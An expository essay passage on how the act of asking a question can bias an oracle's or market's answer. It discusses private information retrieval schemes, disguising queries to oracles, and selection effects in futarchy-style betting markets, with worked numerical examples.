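Alice can avoid influencing the answer if she can find the probability without using her question as an input. For example, a weather service that publishes the chance of rain for every town each morning finishes its calculation before a reader looks up a town, so his choice of town can't affect the forecast. If an oracle stored its probabilities in a similar table, Alice could read the entry for her ticket. The post notes that an oracle might have no such table and calculate each probability only on request. Its designers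 could still have it fill in a table for a fixed list of claims. This is the fixed-list method again, except that the oracle's owner pays for the extra questions.

### Reading stored answers in private

Looking up an entry in a table can't change its existing entries, but it can reveal what Alice is interested in, and so affect the next edition. Cryptographers have an exact solution. *Private Information Retrieval*, first presented in 1995 by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, shows how someone can read one item from a database without its operator learning which. The paper's example is an investor who wants to look up a share price without revealing which share.

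Their simplest scheme uses two servers, each with a copy of the database, a string of bits (zeros and ones). Suppose the string is 1, 0, 1, 1 and Alice wants the bit in position 3.

1. She tosses a coin for each of the four positions to decide whether to include it in a set. Say this gives her positions 1 and 4.
2. She sends this set to the first server.
3. She changes whether position 3 is in the set and sends the result to the second server. Position 3 wasn't in the set, so she adds it and sends positions 1, 3 and 4. If it had been there, she would have removed it.
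4. Each server counts the ones in the positions it received, and replies 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. The first server finds two ones and replies 0. The second finds three and replies 1.
5. Alice compares the replies. If they are the same, her bit is 0, and if they differ, it is 1. Here they differ, so it is 1.

The scheme works because the two sets differ only in position 3, so no other position can make the replies differ.

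The first server receives a set that Alice chose by tossing coins, so each of the 16 possible sets has probability 1/16 whichever position she wants. The same is true of the second server, because changing one fixed position in a random set leaves all 16 sets equally likely.

Chor and colleagues define privacy as this condition. For each server, the probability of each possible query must be the same whichever item the user wants. The design therefore makes selection ignorable. Even if a server analyzed the query with unlimited computing power, its likelihood ratio between any two positions would be one. The server still learns that she asked for something, and when, so she might also want to make her requests on a fixed schedule.

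The privacy disappears if the servers compare the lists they received. One list has positions 1 and 4 and the other has 1, 3 and 4, so she wanted position 3. Chor and colleagues argue that a company selling private access would suffer severe damage if a customer caught it colluding, like a bank caught in fraud. They advise people with more to lose than the company not to rely on this deterrent. Other schemes use more servers and stay private as long as no more than a certain number collude.

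With only one server, perfect privacy requires an exchange at least as long as the whole database. Suppose Alice wants the bit in position 1 of a four-bit string, and fewer than 16 different exchanges with the server are possible. There are 16 possible strings, so at least two of them must allow the same exchange. Say these two differ in position 3. The server mustn't be able to tell which position she wants, so the same exchange must also be possible with either string when she wants position 3. She would then read the same bit for both strings and be wrong about one.

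She might as well download everything, as a newspaper reader does when he buys all the share prices to check one. Two servers can save her most of this, but not with the simple scheme, because describing a random set takes as many bits as there are positions. Suppose a million-bit database is arranged in a square with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. She can use the scheme to choose a column, sending each server 1,000 bits, and each server replies with one bit for every row. She can work out the whole column from the two replies, after exchanging a total of 4,000 bits. Chor and colleagues' best two-server scheme arranges the database as a cube and needs only about 1,200.

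A single server can also be enough if Alice accepts a weaker kind of privacy. In 1997 Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky designed a scheme whose queries contain information about the position she wants, but extracting it would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard.

### When the oracle has to compute

The servers only count ones, in the same way whatever they believe about Alice. But many questions need an oracle that can compute something she can't. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, is about whether she can disguise such a question. She wants f(x) but can't compute it, so she turns x into another input y, gets f(y) from the oracle, and works out f(x) from that.

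For some problems, a questioner can consult an oracle without revealing which answer she wants. Suppose Alice wants to know which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. (Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to solve such problems when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.) She secretly picks 4 at random from the numbers 1 to 6. The fourth power of 3 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4. She multiplies 6 by 4 to get 24, which leaves a remainder of 3, and asks the oracle which power of 3 leaves that remainder instead. The oracle answers 1. Subtracting her secret 4 gives −3, which is equivalent to 3 because the remainders repeat every six powers. The answer is correct, since 3 cubed is 27, which leaves a remainder of 6. The oracle was equally likely to receive any remainder from 1 to 6, so it learned nothing about the one she wanted.

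Other problems are harder to disguise. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) describes Abadi and colleagues' main result as negative. Unless a widely held assumption about computational difficulty is false, a questioner with ordinary computing power can't get the answer to an NP-hard problem from one oracle while hiding everything but the size of her question. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The 1990 paper obtains positive results for several oracles, even if they can collude before the questioning starts.

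Disguising the question wouldn't necessarily solve Alice's original problem, though. These methods give her the same f(x) the oracle would have calculated from the undisguised question. If f is a forecasting program that counts each question as evidence about its answer, she will get 0.53 even with a perfect disguise. The disguise keeps the oracle's owner from learning what she asked, but the update is part of calculating f. To get 0.1, she needs a program that leaves out that update.

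### Traders who learn from the question

A market can also serve as an oracle, and its traders can wonder why someone is asking. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a government in which voters decide what counts as national welfare and betting markets choose the policies. For each proposal, one set of bets predicts welfare if the proposal passes, and another predicts welfare if it doesn't. Bets are called off if their condition isn't met. The proposal becomes law if the market clearly estimates that welfare would be higher with it.

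A comment on *The Observer Effect for belief measurement* suggests that bettors in such markets should update on being asked the question at all. Suppose a company's board can open a market on whether to replace the chief executive. There is an 80 percent chance that the company is sound and its shares are worth $100, and a 20 percent chance that it is in trouble and they are worth $60. Replacing her would lower the value of each share by $5 if the company is sound and raise it by $10 if it is in trouble. The board knows which is true, and opens the market 5 percent of the time if the company is sound and 50 percent of the time if it is in trouble.

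| | P(trouble) | Price if she stays | Price if the board replaces her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders ignore the board's reasons for asking | 0.20 | $92 | $90 |
| Traders update on the question | 0.71 | $71 | $77 |

The traders are right to update, and their new advice is better on average. But most of that advice comes from the board's own information. If the board treats the prices as independent confirmation that the company is in trouble, it makes the same mistake as the doctor with the rash. Updating changes the advice here only because the benefit of replacing her depends on the company's condition. If replacing her added $5 whatever the company's condition, both prices would fall by the same amount when the market opened, and the gap between them wouldn't change.

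The comment also suggests mitigating this problem by having law or ordinary practice require the question. If every company had to open this market each January, asking the question would not be evidence of trouble. The traders would estimate $92 and $90 from their own information, and the board could add what it knew.

The comment seems only partly right to credit Hanson's original proposal with this feature. A market follows automatically once someone makes a proposal, but someone still has to make it. *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, asks how anyone would choose among potentially millions of policies, and worries that the $100,000 fee Hanson suggested would shut many people out. The fee also affects which proposals get made. Hanson suggested possibly paying back ten times the fee if the proposal passed, so someone who pays it to make money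 presumably thinks the proposal has at least a one-in-ten chance of passing.

Requiring that the question be asked also doesn't stop the decision itself from being evidence. Bets on a proposal count only if it passes, so traders have to consider what else would be true in that case. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a half-billion-dollar bronze bull for Times Square. If traders expect the bull to be approved only when the economy is strong, they will predict higher welfare with it than without it, even though building it would do slight harm. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* likewise objects that people treat these conditional prices as measures of a policy's effects.

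Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999, according to *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, and thinks it has manageable solutions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends telling speculators what the decision-makers know, or letting people who have that information trade. Either would also help when the choice to ask a question is itself evidence. Once traders know what the board knows, its choice to ask gives them no further evidence. But letting insiders trade brings back the adverse selection that Glosten and Milgrom described.

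Hanson's other solution is to let chance make a few of the decisions. The decision-makers roll two dice and, if both show a one, toss a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders look at bets that count only if the coin is tossed. The toss is no evidence about the economy, so the prices of these bets should measure the policy's effect. *Futarchy is parasitic* objects that such bets are easy to manipulate because they rarely count. If they count 1 percent of the time, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80 percent of the time, a contractor could bid up its own price and win the contract in 79 percent of cases while risking its money in only 0.5 percent. The essay also claims that traders would go back to pricing in what approval signals. This seems a weaker objection, since traders are paid only when the coin decides, and approval then signals nothing.

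However, rolling the dice does not remove the evidence in the question, because the traders already know by then that someone proposed the policy. Removing that evidence too would require choosing at random which policies get a market.

The evidence that real traders react this way is thin. *Futarchy is parasitic* cites a study of markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s, in which employees bet on whether customers would like a new feature if the company tested it. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. The essay suggests that traders may have taken a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had some merit. Even if they did, they must have overestimated that sign, because traders who judged it correctly would have been right on average about the features Ford tested. According to the study, Ford also never showed some of the features to customers,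 and may have cancelled those bets instead of counting them as losses, which could have made the traders look more optimistic than they were. Ford could have measured the effect by choosing a few features to test at random, telling the traders which ones, and checking whether those features had lower prices than the rest.
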